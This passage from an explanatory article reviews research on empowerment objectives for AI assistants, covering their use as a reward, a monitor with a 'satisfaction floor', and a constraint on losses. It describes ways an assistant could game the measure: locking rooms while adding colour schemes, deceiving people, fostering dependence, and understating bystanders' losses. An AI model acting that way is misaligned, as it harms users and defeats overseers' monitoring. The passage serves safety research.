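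Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they increase human power as the objective measures it. That defence depends on the measure being complete. The misled neighbours get their bridge, but the deception lowers the score only if knowing the truth is on the list of goals.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest repairs. A penalty on the difference between what people believe about others and the behaviour the model predicts for those others would discourage deception. The assistant could also plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down, or of turning into a system that reduces people's power, which would give it a reason to avoid making people dependent on it. In the building where an assistant controls eight doors, for instance, it would be better for the user to have some keys. Planning for the chance that the assistant turns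 into a system that reduces people's power should also make a working pause button more valuable, but Heitzig and Potham give no figures for this.

### Gaming the list of goals

The objective depends on a list of possible goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system can game the choice of that list. If the list comes from the states in the system's own model, the system can do this without editing the list.

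Suppose a user can enter four rooms, and each state is a goal. The assistant locks three rooms and installs a screen with 64 colour schemes. The user's individual power rises from 2 bits to 6. The strong protection for a person's last bit doesn't help, because the colour schemes keep the total far above 1 bit even if the user cannot leave the room. Recording every shade on an existing screen as a separate state would similarly raise the user's measured power without any change to the building.

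Heitzig and Potham hope to derive possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general, so that the system needs no data about each person's goals. This would make it harder to misjudge an individual, but the system could still benefit from errors in the general list. It is safer for the people affected to write the list and for someone outside the system to keep it fixed during training. A separate figure for each goal would show that an exit is locked even when a person has 64 colours to choose from.

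The assistant could also weight the goals by how likely the person is to have them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could start without any beliefs about a person's goals and learn from what they do. The colour schemes would soon lose their weight if the user kept trying the door. This would also help with the voucher if eating a meal were on the list of goals. But it brings back the risk of inferring the wrong goal, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

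### Monitoring without a reward

A measure can also be useful if the assistant never earns anything from it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a *satisfaction floor* for this purpose, a lower bound on goal revelation that evaluators can calculate from records of a system in use. It needs two figures. P̄ is the fraction of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursued. K̄ is the average number of goals on the list that an interaction satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. With N equally likely goals, a goal chosen at random would be satisfied with probability q = K̄/N, and

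$$\text{Rev} \ge \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{q} + (1-\bar P)\log_2 \frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side measures how far the success rate is from chance. Unlike the floor based on individual power, it also works when one course of events can satisfy several goals. Suppose there are four goals and each interaction satisfies exactly one:

| People attain the goal they pursued | Floor, out of a maximum of 2 bits |
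|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 |
| 0% | 0.42 |

The last row is positive because, even when people never get what they want, an observer who sees the outcome can rule out one of the four goals. With only two goals, ruling one out identifies the other, so a voting machine that swaps every vote between two candidates gets the full 1 bit, the same as a machine that works perfectly. An evaluator must therefore always report the success rate and the rate expected by chance beside the floor.

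Overlapping goals reduce the floor even if people succeed just as often. If each interaction satisfies two of the four goals, chance alone gives a 50 per cent success rate, and the floor for a 90 per cent success rate is only 0.53 bits. Small samples also make the floor uncertain. With 100 independent interactions, a measured rate of 90 per cent has a standard error of 3 percentage points. A rate two standard errors lower, 84 per cent, would reduce the floor in the table from 1.37 to 1.11 bits.

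The records must also include the goal each person pursued, but people may stop pursuing goals that a service no longer supports. Suppose a service blocks one of the four goals, and the people who wanted it leave. The recorded success rate is still 90 per cent, but the rate across all four goals is now 67.5 per cent. If each interaction still satisfies one goal, the floor is 0.58 bits, not 1.37. Evaluators can avoid this error by assigning goals to test users at random.

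Ruiz-Serra and colleagues insist that the floor is not a training signal, because rewarding a system for its score on a measure makes the measure unreliable. Developers can cause the same problem indirectly if they keep adjusting an assistant until the monitor shows a good figure, because they are then selecting for that figure even though the assistant is never rewarded for it. They should therefore hold back some goals and test users for a final check.

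### Limiting losses

A third use is a constraint. The assistant pursues an ordinary task but may not reduce anyone's options by more than a set amount:

$$E_k^{(i)}(s \mid \pi) \ge E_k^{(i)}(s \mid \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \delta \quad \text{for every person } i.$$

Here δ is the largest permitted loss relative to the reference policy. With δ = 0.5 bits, the assistant could not move the cart, however much the user gained.

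| Use | What the assistant gains from a higher score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | More reward, usually without a limit | The assistant searches for every error in the measure |
| Monitor | Nothing | It detects losses only after they happen |
| Constraint | Permission to act, until it meets the limit | It can forbid useful actions, or all actions |

Heitzig and Potham suggest a constraint on aggregate power instead. For ρ = 1, an action is permissible if

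$$\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\big] \le \frac{2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r},$$

where s′ is the next state. The right-hand side corresponds to a future in which aggregate power stays at its present level. This still allows exchanges between people. With ξ = 1, one person could fall from 3 bits to 2 if another rose from 1 bit to 2, whereas a limit of 0.5 bits per person would forbid it. The standard also moves with the present, so if power falls by accident, the lower level becomes the new standard. Heitzig and Potham mention a fixed comparison with the starting state as another possibility, which would avoid this.

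A constraint removes much of the assistant's incentive to hoard options or change people, because the assistant gains nothing by doing more than the limit requires. But the assistant still has an incentive to use a model that understates the bystander's losses, since such a model permits more actions. Someone other than the assistant should therefore supply and check the model.

The limit also needs exceptions. An assistant that redeems the meal voucher on request reduces its owner's empowerment by 3 bits, so people must be able to waive the limit for themselves, though not for others. A strict limit in bits would forbid the town's switch to clean water, which reduced the resident's empowerment by 1 bit. A limit on each person's chance of attaining important goals, such as staying healthy, would permit the clean water and still protect the bystander's exit.

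Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint of this kind may leave no permissible action. In a fire, for example, closing a door may trap one person and leaving it open may endanger another. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the assistant should do in such cases, such as choosing the smallest loss for the person worst affected or handing the decision to a human. Heitzig and Potham analyse only maximising their measure, so they do not show how often a constrained assistant would face such a case.
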